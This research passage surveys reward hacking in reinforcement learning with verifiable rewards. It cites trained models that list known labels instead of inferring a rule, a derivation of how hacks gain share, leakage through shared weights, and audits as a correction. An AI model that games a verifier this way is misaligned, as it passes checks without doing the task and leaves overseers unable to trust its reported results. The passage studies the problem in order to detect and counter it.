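A program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned verifier. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks learned verifiers below executable ones and reports that agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward can no longer be checked mechanically. But code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call such accepted but wrong answers hacks. They cite an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier tested only whether the answer gave the right labels for those examples, so the trained models often listed the labels instead of inferring the rule.

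At the KL-penalised optimum, this problem is limited. A correct answer and a hack both have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays as it was in the starting model. Gradient training can change the ratio. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer, $p_H$ that of a hack, and $p$ their sum. If there is one prompt and the model has a separate adjustable score for each of the three outcomes (correct, hack and rejected), the result of Moya and colleagues reduces to

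$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p)\,(p_H-p_G),$$

where $t$ is training time. Whichever kind of accepted answer is more common gains on the other. If 60% of the answers are hacks and 5% are correct, the reward rises while the share of correct answers falls.

In this simple case, rare hacks become rarer relative to correct answers. But a real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, and it can make initially rare hacks spread.

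Moya and colleagues also prove that developers cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. The prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether or not the answers the verifier accepts are correct. Developers need outside information, such as audits that check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In the paper's language model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend.

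*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage on tasks with an exact reward. It compares training on that reward with training on verifiers that each have one deliberate flaw. One verifier that accepted too much reduced the true reward in every repetition, significantly in most, and a second lenient verifier did more harm. Models trained on the exact reward kept their performance when transferred.
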